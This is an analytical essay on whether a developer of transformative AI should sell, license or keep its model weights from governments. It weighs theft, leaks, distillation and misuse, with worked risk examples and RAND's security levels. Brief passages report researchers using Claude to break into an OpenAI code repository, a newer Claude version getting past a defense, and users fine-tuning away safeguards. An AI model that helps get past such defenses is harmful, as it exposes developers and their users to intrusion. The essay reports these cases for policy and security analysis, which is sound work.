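# Selling or Licensing Transformative AI to Governments, or Keeping It Private

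## Transformative AI and the ways a developer can share it with a government

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the economy or the balance of military power about as much as the industrial revolution did. The company that trains such a system (the developer) initially controls it and must decide who else may have it. A government is an obvious candidate because it has money, soldiers and an intelligence service, and it may try to take the system even if the developer doesn't offer it. A developer worried about theft might sell or license the system to a government it trusts, or keep it private and spend the money on better security. The effect of each choice depends on what exactly the developer hands over, which is less obvious with AI than with a house or a patent.

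The term "transformative AI" comes from philanthropy. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2016 post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky defined it as AI that brings on a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant the term to cover more than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", since a system could transform the economy without matching people at everything. Because readers tended to underestimate the scale of this comparison, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. The jump after the industrial revolution is far larger than the effect of the Black Death or of both world wars. The definition is still imprecise. *The Transformative Potential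 of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) divides the concept into three levels, reserves the top one for change on this scale, and acknowledges that nobody can say for certain beforehand which level a given kind of system will reach. A developer and a government may therefore have to negotiate over a system without knowing what its effects will be.

### What a trained system consists of

A modern AI system is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. Developers train it on examples rather than writing its abilities by hand, and an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths when the system makes mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. After training, these strengths, called the model weights, are a very long list of numbers in a file. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough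 computers can run the system.

Producing the file is the expensive part. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, skilled labor and computing. RAND (2024), a US policy research institute, focused its study of AI theft on weights largely because they are the product of all that spending. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To run the model, someone with a stolen file needs only computers and the architecture (the plan of how the layers fit together), and may be able to infer the architecture from the file.

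Although each token is cheap, running the system at a large scale would still be expensive. A state that wanted it to do the work of a million analysts would need data centers full of chips, and a thief with a few machines could get only a small fraction of that work from it.

The file also leaves out much of what the developer knows. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how in a company's code, its documents and the heads of its staff. A weight file gives its holder a working system at once, while insights let a holder with the necessary chips and people build the next one. Insights are also harder to protect, because some of the most valuable are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They also improve quickly. About every eight months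 between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance.

A government that buys only the weights of today's best system may therefore hold something that looks ordinary in a few years. Even if the developer hands over every copy, it still employs the people who could train a replacement. A serious contract would have to cover the developer's staff as well as the weights.

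### Theft, leakage and release

A copy of a weight file works exactly as well as the original, and a thief can make one without removing the developer's file.

Theft means taking a copy of the weights without the developer's permission in order to use it. A spy service that steals weights will normally keep them to itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, uses "leakage" for weights that become widely available without the developer's consent, and gives Meta's LLaMA-1 as an example. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing LLaMA-1 and a model from the French company Mistral. Release is the developer's own choice to publish the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Elon Musk's xAI did with Grok-1. A theft may therefore give the weights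 to only one new holder, perhaps a rival state, while a leak or a release makes them available to everyone with enough computers to use them.

A rival can also get much of the model's ability without obtaining the file, by training its own model on answers from the developer's model. This is called distillation, and any developer that lets outsiders use its system risks it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can neither withdraw access nor police what people do with them, as the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, pointed out in 2024. Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party could control it. Users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) and then share the altered version.

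Much the same is true of a copy that a developer hands over under contract. When the license ends, a court may order the licensee to delete the file, but the developer has no ordinary technical means to retrieve it. If the licensee is a state with classified data centers, the developer may be unable to check whether the file was deleted.

### Four parts of ownership

Arguments on this subject are often about whether the state will "nationalize" a developer, meaning take ownership of the company or its assets. The Cairo Review's 2026 article *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word obscures as much as it explains, and focuses instead on who has custody, who has access, and who has authority over release and the final say. Adding money to that list gives a workable way to divide ownership into four parts.

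Custody is physical and technical possession of the weights. Use rights are permission to run the system, subject to any limits. They can be fine-grained. NTIA's *Policy approaches*, for example, describes "structured access", under which different people have permission to run a model, fine-tune it or build it into other products. Decision rights are the authority to decide whether anyone releases, changes, copies or shuts down the system. The right to profits is the claim on what the system earns.

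Different parties can hold these parts, and already do. A developer that rents its servers shares custody, in a sense, with a cloud company. Decision rights can also move on their own. In mid-2026, the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public model from the developer Anthropic. According to Anthropic, officials believed they had learned of a way around the model's safeguards; the company thought the problem too limited to justify the restriction. During the dispute, the government took over only the decision about whether the public could use the model, and Anthropic kept its weights and its claim on the profits.

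The four parts are harder to separate in practice than on paper. A party with custody and enough computers can run the system however it likes, and the other side has only a contract to rely on. A user without custody can no longer use the system if the developer cuts off access.

### The options

The options below run roughly from the least that a developer can give up to the most. (The shareholding fits the order badly, since it can leave the system itself untouched.)

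| Option | Custody | Use rights | Decision rights | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the system in-house | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Selling products made with it | Developer | Developer; the government gets results only | Developer | Developer, through sales |
| Hosted access | Developer, often with a cloud company | Both, the government within agreed terms | Developer | Developer, through fees |
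| License with weights on government computers | Both hold copies | Both, the government within the license | Developer under the contract; the government can act on its own copy | Developer, through fees |
| Government shareholding | Developer | Developer | Developer, unless the shares carry enough votes | Both |
| Exclusive sale | Government | Government | Government | Government; the developer has the price |
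| Compelled taking | Government, if it takes the weights | Government, as far as the taking extends | Government, as far as the taking extends | Government, if it takes the business; the developer has a claim to compensation |

A developer that keeps the system in-house uses it for its own research and gives outsiders no access. It could instead sell what the system produces, such as a drug design or a list of flaws in a ministry's software, while still being the only one to run it.

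With hosted access, the government queries the system directly over a network while the weights stay with the developer. The developer can watch for misuse and refuse or disconnect a customer. But this oversight means the developer may see what an intelligence agency is asking, which is one reason an agency might want its own copy.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced in August 2025 that its supercomputer Venado, by then on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research, including work on how plutonium ages. Researchers at two sister laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. According to a press report quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with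 the US national laboratories*, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security and advice on safety from its own researchers with security clearances. OpenAI was trying to keep some decision rights after giving up sole custody of the weights.

A government that owns shares in a developer receives part of the profits, but it can vote on company decisions only if the shares carry voting rights. The proposals of 2026 differ widely in size. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* covers both the 5% stake OpenAI suggested and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that seeks 50% of the voting shares.

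In an exclusive sale, the developer keeps no working copy of the system and no right to use it. This is hard to carry out because the seller cannot easily show that it deleted every other copy, and that deletion is most of what a buyer of exclusivity is paying for.

In a compelled taking, the government orders the transfer of some or all of the same things. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, but the journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), wants the state to expropriate the AI companies and suggests giving their owners "$20 and bus fare". Adam Thierer rejects state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and says that every big technological revolution eventually produces demands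 for it.

A government would probably start with milder forms of compulsion than outright seizure. The Cairo Review expects Washington to move in stages, starting with duties to report and test, then government permission for certain deployments, then classified development and priority access for the state. Seizure would become a serious option only in a crisis or if those measures failed. People call the earlier stages soft nationalization, in which state control grows through contracts, security rules and review of releases while the company stays in private hands. In the table's terms, the developer gradually loses decision rights while the other columns hardly change, so it could lose much of what it might have sold without ever receiving an offer.

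### How the question became practical

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) predicted that governments would try to take over any project on their territory that looked close to building a machine far more intelligent than people. The idea remained mostly hypothetical for a decade. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* predicted a US government AI project, and that November a commission that advises Congress recommended an AI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

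By 2026, companies had systems that a state badly wanted. Early in the year the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over whether the company could rule out certain military uses. Anthropic also withheld its model Mythos from the general public because of its skill at cyberattack, and gave access only to chosen technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review argues that a developer that does this has already conceded the central premise of state control, that some abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That doesn't quite follow, since a company can consistently think a system too dangerous either to sell openly or to give to a government, but officials could understandably draw the same conclusion. An executive order in June set up a voluntary channel through which developers can give the government 30 days of access to a model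 before release. The order rejected compulsory licensing, although several AI executives reportedly came to believe that the government expects early access.

Those who favor a transfer argue first that a private company cannot stop a determined foreign state from stealing a system this valuable. They think the system would be safer with a trusted government, meaning one whose laws and institutions are likely to restrain its use of the system even after a change of leaders. They therefore think the developer should sell while it still has something exclusive to offer.

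People who want to keep the system private worry more about the buyer. They think a government that already controls an army and police would face too few checks if it also had transformative AI, and that no condition in a sale contract would bind it for long. They would rather improve the developer's security, or let the government use the system without giving it the weights.

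## The argument for selling a system that is likely to be stolen

The argument for a transfer has four premises:

1. A private developer that keeps a transformative AI system will probably lose it to a hostile state or to criminals.
2. A trusted government would lose it less often.
3. The trusted government would use the system better than the thief would.
4. The transfer does no greater harm of its own.

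Therefore the developer should transfer the system to the government.

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, if "trusted" means anything, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Because a theft leaves the original in place, the government and a thief could both end up with the system, so the developer isn't choosing between them. Selling makes theft less likely (by premise 2) but doesn't rule it out, and it guarantees that the government has the system. The argument therefore depends mostly on how much less likely theft becomes, and on what the government might do with a system it would not otherwise have.

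### Why a start-up might fail to guard it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an influential defense of premises 1 and 2 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in his *Situational Awareness* series. He complained that AI companies compared their security with that of other start-ups when they should have been thinking about foreign spy services. He read Google DeepMind's published scale of security levels as implying that a developer needs level 3 to hold off a country like North Korea, and level 4 to have any chance against a priority effort by the most capable states. DeepMind rated itself at level 0, and Aschenbrenner thought its security might be the best in the industry. These assessments date from 2024, so a developer deciding now would have to assess its own security.

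He thought AI companies could probably learn to resist ordinary industrial espionage. Quantitative trading firms keep their secrets, even though an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. But his claim was about a state that makes the theft its top priority and puts billions of dollars and thousands of people into it. A security expert told him that in that case China would probably get the weights even if the company had made an all-out private effort to protect them, and that only something close to a government project could bring the probability down to single digits.

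That estimate matters a great deal to the argument, but it is one unnamed person's judgment. The reasons behind it are easier to assess. A government can investigate employees' private lives, imprison people who leak, and put data centers under military-grade guard. It can also call on the NSA, the US agency that spies on foreign communications and so knows how such attacks work. Premise 1 also depends on a rival having realized what the system is worth. Aschenbrenner thought China's leadership probably hadn't yet, which he believed gave American companies some time to catch up.

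He most feared the theft of a system that could do AI research by itself. A thief with enough computers could use it to build its successor, and the original developer's lead would vanish. He also expected the theft to make the developer less careful. A developer with a lead of a year or two can stop for some months to check that a system is safe, but one with a lead of a month or two probably wouldn't stop. The harm of a theft therefore includes how the developer and its government respond.

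In *IV. The Project*, a later essay in the series, Aschenbrenner says that security alone is, in some sense, enough to make a government project necessary. He also argues separately that companies can misuse a system too, which bears on premise 4. He thinks the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, and he trusts the restraints on that government more than those on a company. He says American courts, laws and military norms have lasted for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test.

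But he doesn't conclude that a developer should sell. He expects something more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between AI companies, cloud companies and the state, with civilian products following once the danger has passed. He argues for government security and a government chain of command, and a developer could accept the security without selling anything.

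The support for premise 2 is weaker. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's security record is imperfect, and his list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including people who had run hacking campaigns for states, warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. A government might still be much safer than a start-up, but the decision depends on how much safer, and the "single digits" figure is a guess.

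### Whom a leading developer should share with

A leading developer has to worry about more than theft. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky (2022) described an "AI deployment problem", which is how and when to build and use powerful AI systems without knowing how safe they are or how close others are to using their own. In *Racing through a minefield*, published that December, he compared this problem to a race in which a single mine endangers all the runners. A developer that goes too fast may set off a mine, but going too slowly may give the lead to another developer that will set one off.

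Karnofsky divides AI developers into cautious and incautious, according to how seriously they take the risk that an AI system will develop dangerous aims. He wants cautious developers to share information about the dangers, and about safety methods that work, with almost everyone. He wants them to withhold anything that would help an incautious group build or run such a system, especially the weights, since a thief may be much less careful than the original developer. He suspects that the necessary security goes well beyond what a business would normally pay for. It can be hard to decide whether to share a technique, because the same technique can make a system both safer and more capable.

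On this view, a developer should ask whether a government is cautious as well as whether it can keep a secret. A defense ministry might guard the weights perfectly but deploy the system too early because it feared a rival. That government would satisfy premise 2 and still be the wrong recipient. However, the developer isn't an impartial judge of this. Karnofsky warns that anyone with a powerful system can easily come to believe that it is safer than other people's, and the same bias could lead a company to underrate a government's caution.

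### A rule for comparing the risks

The danger of theft and the danger of a careless or hostile government fit into one comparison. The expected harm of an event is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. Adding the expected harm from theft to the expected harm from misuse gives one total for keeping the system and another for selling it, and the developer should sell if selling has the lower total. That is the same as saying:

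This argument favors selling the system if the sale would reduce the expected harm from theft by more than it would increase the expected harm from misuse. The expected harm from each is its probability multiplied by the harm it would cause.

Misuse here means grave harm caused by the system's lawful holder or by a faction within that holder. The worst case is a seizure of power. A developer could also misuse the system, so the right-hand side includes only the risk that the sale adds.

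Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that a sale cuts the risk of theft from 50% to 30%, and that a theft would do 100 units of harm. The gain is 0.2 × 100 = 20. Suppose also that the sale raises the risk of misuse from 5% to 10%, and that misuse would do 300 units of harm, because an army and a police force make a misused system more dangerous. The cost is 0.05 × 300 = 15, so the developer should sell. (In total, keeping the system has an expected harm of 50 + 15 = 65, and selling it 30 + 30 = 60.)

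Suppose instead that the government guards the system slightly less well, so the risk of theft falls only to 40%. The gain drops to 10 while the loss is still 15, so the developer should keep the system. Selling is better only if the risk falls below 35%. Nobody can estimate a spy service's chances to within five percentage points, so the rule won't settle the question with numbers like these, but it does show which numbers the two sides need to argue about.

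The rule also shows that premise 1 matters less than its position in the argument suggests. The left-hand side contains the difference between the two theft risks, which can be small even when the risk at the company is high. If thieves have a 95% chance of success against the company and an 85% chance against the government, the gain is 10 and the developer should keep the system, even though it will almost certainly be stolen. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's case, because the more impressive his examples of what spies can do, the more they cast doubt on premise 2 as well as supporting premise 1.

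The rule accounts only for whether a theft happens, but when it happens may be just as important. A sale that only postponed the theft by a year would still be worth something if the government spent that year fixing the weaknesses the stolen system could attack.

The rule doesn't include the price either. A payment moves money from taxpayers to shareholders without directly changing either risk, but the developer may use the money to train a stronger system, which it would then have to guard. If the developer sells one system exclusively but faces no limit on building the next, the risk of theft could stay about the same.

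### When a license adds a second copy

The example so far has assumed that a sale moves the system from one place to another. A nonexclusive license that puts the weights on government computers adds a copy, which gives thieves another place to steal the system from.

In a new example with invented numbers, thieves have a 50% chance of stealing the company's copy and a 20% chance of stealing the government's. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both copies stay safe is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so thieves have a 60% chance of getting at least one. Giving the government a copy therefore raises the risk of theft from 50% to 60%, even though the government protects its copy better than the company does.

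The risks may not be independent, since the same spy service might attack both sites through the same flawed software. The combined risk is 50% if every thief who could break into the government's site would also have broken into the company's, and 70% if the two kinds of break-in never coincide. It can't fall below 50% while the company's own site stays as it was, so licensing still wouldn't reduce the risk of theft.

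The result changes if the government also secures the company's site. With the license in place, the combined risk falls below 50% only if the government brings the company's own risk below 37.5%. The table assumes that the government goes further and raises the company's site to the government's own standard.

| Arrangement | Theft risk at the company | Theft risk at the government | Chance of losing at least one copy |
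|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the system | 50% | No copy | 50% |
| License, company's site unchanged | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| License, government also secures the company's site | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Exclusive sale, with every company copy deleted | No copy | 20% | 20% |
| Government secures the company's site and takes no copy | 20% | No copy | 20% |

The options in the last two rows carry the same risk of theft, but the last one doesn't give the government the system. If a government can protect a company's data center as well as its own, the risk of theft is a reason to ask for guards but not a reason to sell. However, the company's researchers would have to accept vetting and monitoring, and a government might not want to pay to protect something it can't use, though the company could offer it hosted access in return. Guards who control the building could also take the weights if their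 superiors ordered it, so some of the risk of misuse would remain.

Real systems would also have more than two copies. Aschenbrenner points out that the data centers for running a system are likely to be larger than those for training it, and he worries that developers will protect them less well. If ten sites each had an independent 5% risk of theft, thieves would have about a 40% chance of getting into at least one. A government that bought a system to keep it safe might hold it in one vault, but a government that wanted it to do the work of a million analysts would have to put copies wherever it had the chips, which would raise the risk of theft.

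### Leo Szilard's secret patent

The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard gave a dangerous idea to a trusted government to keep it out of the wrong hands. In London in 1933, he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases the neutrons that cause the next. He applied for a British patent the following year. Patents are normally published, but British law let an inventor keep a weapons patent secret by assigning it to the Crown. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site, Szilard offered his to the government for free. The War Office turned it down in October 1935, and the Admiralty, which ran the navy, accepted it in February 1936.

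Szilard was afraid of atomic bombs. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, quotes him as saying that the discovery of fission (the splitting of uranium atoms) revived "all the hopes and fears" he had had in 1934 and 1935. In return for secrecy, he gave up any payment, the freedom to publish the patent when he liked, and public credit for it until 1949. He still knew the idea and went on working on it.

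The secrecy achieved very little at first, partly because the patent didn't describe a bomb. Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and one of his examples passed pairs of neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium, which wouldn't have worked. The Nuclear Museum, citing the historian Alex Wellerstein, says that parts of the patent were wrong. By December 1938 Szilard had given up. According to his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he wrote to the Admiralty proposing to withdraw the patent, then heard about fission before the letter arrived. He cancelled the withdrawal in January 1939. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered fission in Germany, the country he was most worried about, without needing his patent.

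Szilard then wanted physicists in Britain, France and the United States to keep it secret as well if fission turned out to release neutrons. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10% and called it remote. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it means that we may die of it, which is the same reasoning as the decision rule. Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons on March 3, and Fermi's group confirmed them. The Columbia physicists held back their papers while they argued about publishing, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published the same finding on March 18. As with the two copies, one holder was enough to let the secret out. Szilard still wanted to withhold the papers, but Fermi now saw no point in it, and the department decided to publish.

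A later attempt at secrecy went better. In 1940 Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found it suitable for slowing them down in a chain reaction. Szilard persuaded him, reluctantly, not to publish. Early the next year the German physicist Walther Bothe made a mistaken measurement and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. According to Aschenbrenner, who draws on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, the Germans had no published figure to check this against and turned to heavy water, which was a decisive mistake. If that is right, secrecy did a great deal of good, but it came from a few scientists withholding one measurement and had nothing to do with the Admiralty's patent.

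The case supports premise 2 a little, since the Admiralty could give Szilard a legal secrecy that he couldn't arrange alone. It mainly shows that the harm of theft is easy to overstate, because guarding a secret stops people from copying it but not from discovering it themselves. If a rival would build an equivalent system within a year anyway, theft only gives them that system up to a year earlier, and the developer should count only the harm from that earlier access as the "harm of theft" in the rule. That harm might still be enormous, as the graphite result perhaps shows.

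The Admiralty was also an unusually harmless recipient, because it had no use for the patent beyond keeping it secret. A government that pays for transformative AI will want to run it. Szilard's later dealings with the United States are a closer parallel. He drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, and later helped build the first reactor. According to the Nuclear Museum, he was uneasy about the military's dominant role in the Manhattan Project, and after Germany surrendered he organized colleagues to press for limits on the bomb's use. He had wanted the bomb to counter a German one, but by the time the government used it against Japan, the decision was not his.

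### Options the argument leaves out

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if keeping the system and transferring it are the developer's only options. The developer could also delay, decide not to build the system, delete it, or publish it.

People who otherwise disagree support delay. *The Leopold Model*, a response to Aschenbrenner, agrees that America needs to fix its security problems but opposes any push to reach advanced AI faster. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to spend almost without limit on expertise, information and legal powers while putting off heavy regulation, because nobody can predict what transformative AI will be like and competent institutions take years to build. Their advice is for governments, but a developer could also decide to wait, since it can still sell the system next year but can't take the weights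 back after a sale.

Delay is more useful before training, when there are no weights to steal, though a thief can still go after the developer's methods. Once the weights exist, each month of waiting gives thieves another month to take them, so delay helps only if security is improving faster than the attackers are. Other companies may not wait. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, said he thinks many AI companies want to race, and rejected the idea that the race is a coordination failure among companies that would all rather slow down.

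A developer might also hope that delay remains possible after a transfer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a government project set risk thresholds at which work must halt, and let both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause. But the seller would be relying on the buyer to obey these rules, and a government that bought the system because it feared a rival would be under pressure to break them.

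A developer can prevent theft of the system's weights by not building the system, or by deleting it before anyone has taken a copy. The decision rule doesn't account for these options properly because it leaves out the system's benefits. In the first example, keeping the system had an expected harm of 65 and selling it 60. Deleting it has an expected harm of zero, since there is nothing left to steal or misuse. A developer that still doesn't want to delete it must think its benefits are worth more than 60, perhaps because it would cure diseases or keep a less careful developer from taking the lead.

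The comparison between keeping and selling should also include those benefits, so an argument for selling that covers only theft and misuse is incomplete. Suppose the system would do 100 units of good in the developer's hands but only 90 in the government's, because officials would classify it and fewer people could use it. Keeping it then has a net value of 100 − 65 = 35 and selling it has a net value of 90 − 60 = 30, so the developer should keep it. If the government would make better use of the system than the developer, the benefits would favor selling instead.

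Publishing the weights makes theft pointless because everyone has them. Openness also has a respectable tradition in science, and when Szilard and his friends first argued for secrecy about fission, Niels Bohr told them that secrecy must never enter physics. Publication would also prevent a company or a government from having the system to itself. But it gives the weights to every hostile state and criminal group in premise 1 at once, and nobody can undo it. For a system that could help design weapons, this seems worse than a 50% chance of theft by one state, which would probably keep the weights to itself. The case for publishing is stronger when the system is useful but not very dangerous, but then there is also little reason to sell it to a government for safekeeping.

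### A seller's reasons to exaggerate

A developer that wants to sell has a reason to exaggerate the threat, and the buyer will find it hard to check its claims. Critics raised the general worry before there was any actual offer. A 2024 critique in Lawfare objected that if superintelligence is only a few years off, national security officials can justify nearly anything, including nationalizing the companies. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for advanced AI alongside his essays, so he stood to gain if people took his forecasts seriously. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his account of the danger helps to bring it about. If American companies announce that their systems will decide the next war, foreign spy services may believe them and try harder to steal the weights,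 which would raise the risk that the sale was supposed to reduce.

None of this shows that the threat is small. A developer with money at stake may still be right, and it also has reasons to play the danger down. If it admits that it can't protect its weights, it may lose customers and invite regulation. The admission also makes an exclusive sale less valuable, since much of the value lies in nobody else having the system. A buyer who hears that the company's security is hopeless will wonder whether somebody already has it. A profit-minded seller would therefore want to say that theft is likely soon but hasn't happened yet, and the buyer should be most suspicious of that claim.

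Giving the system away would remove the profit motive, but it might not convince anyone. Szilard asked for no money, and the War Office still turned him down. A more direct test would be to let the government's own specialists try to steal the weights before anyone discusses a price. Aschenbrenner wanted the NSA to run such tests continually. Both sides would then have a rough estimate of the theft risk if the developer keeps the system. The developer also needs an estimate for the government's site, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to tell a company how often its own defenses fail.

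## How AI systems are stolen or copied, and how far a government can protect them

A developer can lose its advantage in three ways, though the argument for selling treats theft as one event. A thief can copy the weights or steal research secrets (the algorithmic insights behind the system), and a rival can distill the system through ordinary customer accounts. An exclusive sale would protect against some of these much better than others.

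| Loss | What the rival gets | What an exclusive sale would change |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A working copy of today's system | The weights move to a site that may be safer, provided the developer really deletes its own copies |
| Stolen research secrets | Help with building its own next system | Very little, because the developer's staff still know the secrets |
| Distillation | An imitation, usually a weaker one | Distillation of this system stops if the government keeps it from the public |

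A sale would stop distillation most reliably, but the developer could also stop it without selling. Whoever owns the model, nobody can collect its answers if it has no outside users. Anthropic got most of this protection for Mythos by limiting access to chosen organizations. A developer that does this gives up revenue from everyone else, which a government's payment could replace. A nonexclusive license wouldn't help if the developer kept selling access to the public.

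Research secrets are much harder to hand over, because the developer's engineers would still know them after the sale. A government could protect that knowledge only by bringing the engineers under its own security rules, and it could do that without buying a model.

### What outsiders have taken so far

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a spy service stole the weights of a leading American model. The two leaks that RAND counted apparently came from people who had received a copy with the developer's permission. Meta had sent LLaMA-1 to approved researchers before it appeared on a public message board in 2023, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer for leaking the company's model in 2024. For a developer considering licensing its weights, leaks by authorized recipients are probably a greater concern than theft by spies.

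The lack of confirmed thefts by spies is only weak evidence that none have happened. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey pointed out that most of the targets on the NSA's leaked lists never appeared in public reports of break-ins. Jeffrey, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on Anthropic's security team, expected that states had already stolen weights and important research from AI companies.

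There is more evidence about the theft of research secrets. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's designs from employees' discussions. CryptoSlate, relaying a New York Times report, says the intruder didn't reach any code or the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives thought the intruder was a private individual with no foreign ties and didn't tell the FBI. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI supercomputers.

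In the summer of 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, used Anthropic's Claude to take over an OpenAI employee's account and reach an internal code repository (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*). Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the repository held "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". The researchers went from a first look to internal access in under 72 hours, according to The Hacker News, a security news site. They proposed a harmless change to the code to prove they had access, then stopped. OpenAI fixed the problem about 14 hours after they reported it and later paid them $6,500.

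The researchers got into a code repository, and nothing in the coverage suggests they could have reached the weights. The result is still worrying for premise 1, because a spy service has far more people than Hacktron and no reason to report what it finds. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes Hacktron as a small firm in India. According to Deutscher, one defense stopped the researchers while they were using an older version of Claude, but Anthropic released a new version the next day, and that version quickly found a way past it.

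Employees and suppliers can also let an intruder in. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that malicious code in third-party software had reached two employees' devices and taken some login credentials from its code repositories, but said it had lost no intellectual property. In October the authorities arrested a former OpenAI employee on a charge of hiding a recording device in its San Francisco offices. Court filings mention WhatsApp contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to The Hacker News, but the charge is secret recording, not spying for a state, and remains unproven. If true, the allegation closely matches RAND's warning that the most valuable insights are short enough to overhear.

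### The distillation advisory of September 2026

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US agency responsible for defending civilian networks) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that since at least late 2024 these Chinese firms have extracted billions of tokens, over millions of requests, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They describe distillation as the core of the firms' strategy, and say the firms used resellers and proxies to get around American companies' ban on users in China.

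The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, and that R1 came out in early 2025. Those American models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, or they may have given the wrong dates. The list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems don't refute the main charge, but they are a reason not to rely on every detail.

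China rejected the advisory within a day or so. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called on Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and smears, and said that China's AI comes from self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the ministry didn't address the allegations against any particular company, and that the companies hadn't publicly rebutted them. China also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

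If the agencies are right, Chinese rivals have been copying the abilities of American developers' models for about two years without taking any weights. Better security for the weights wouldn't have prevented this. The agencies advise developers to look for suspicious patterns of use, give subtly altered answers to accounts they suspect, and share what they learn with one another and with cloud companies. A private company can do all of this, and the government gave the advice for free. These measures may not be enough, because a rival can also buy other people's conversations with a model from third parties, which Martindale considers much harder to stop than direct collection.

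### RAND's five security levels

Most people measure security against the theft of weights on a scale that RAND published in 2024. Each level corresponds to a kind of attacker, and a developer reaches a level if it can probably stop attackers of that kind from taking its weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
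| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading spy services | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable spy services | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

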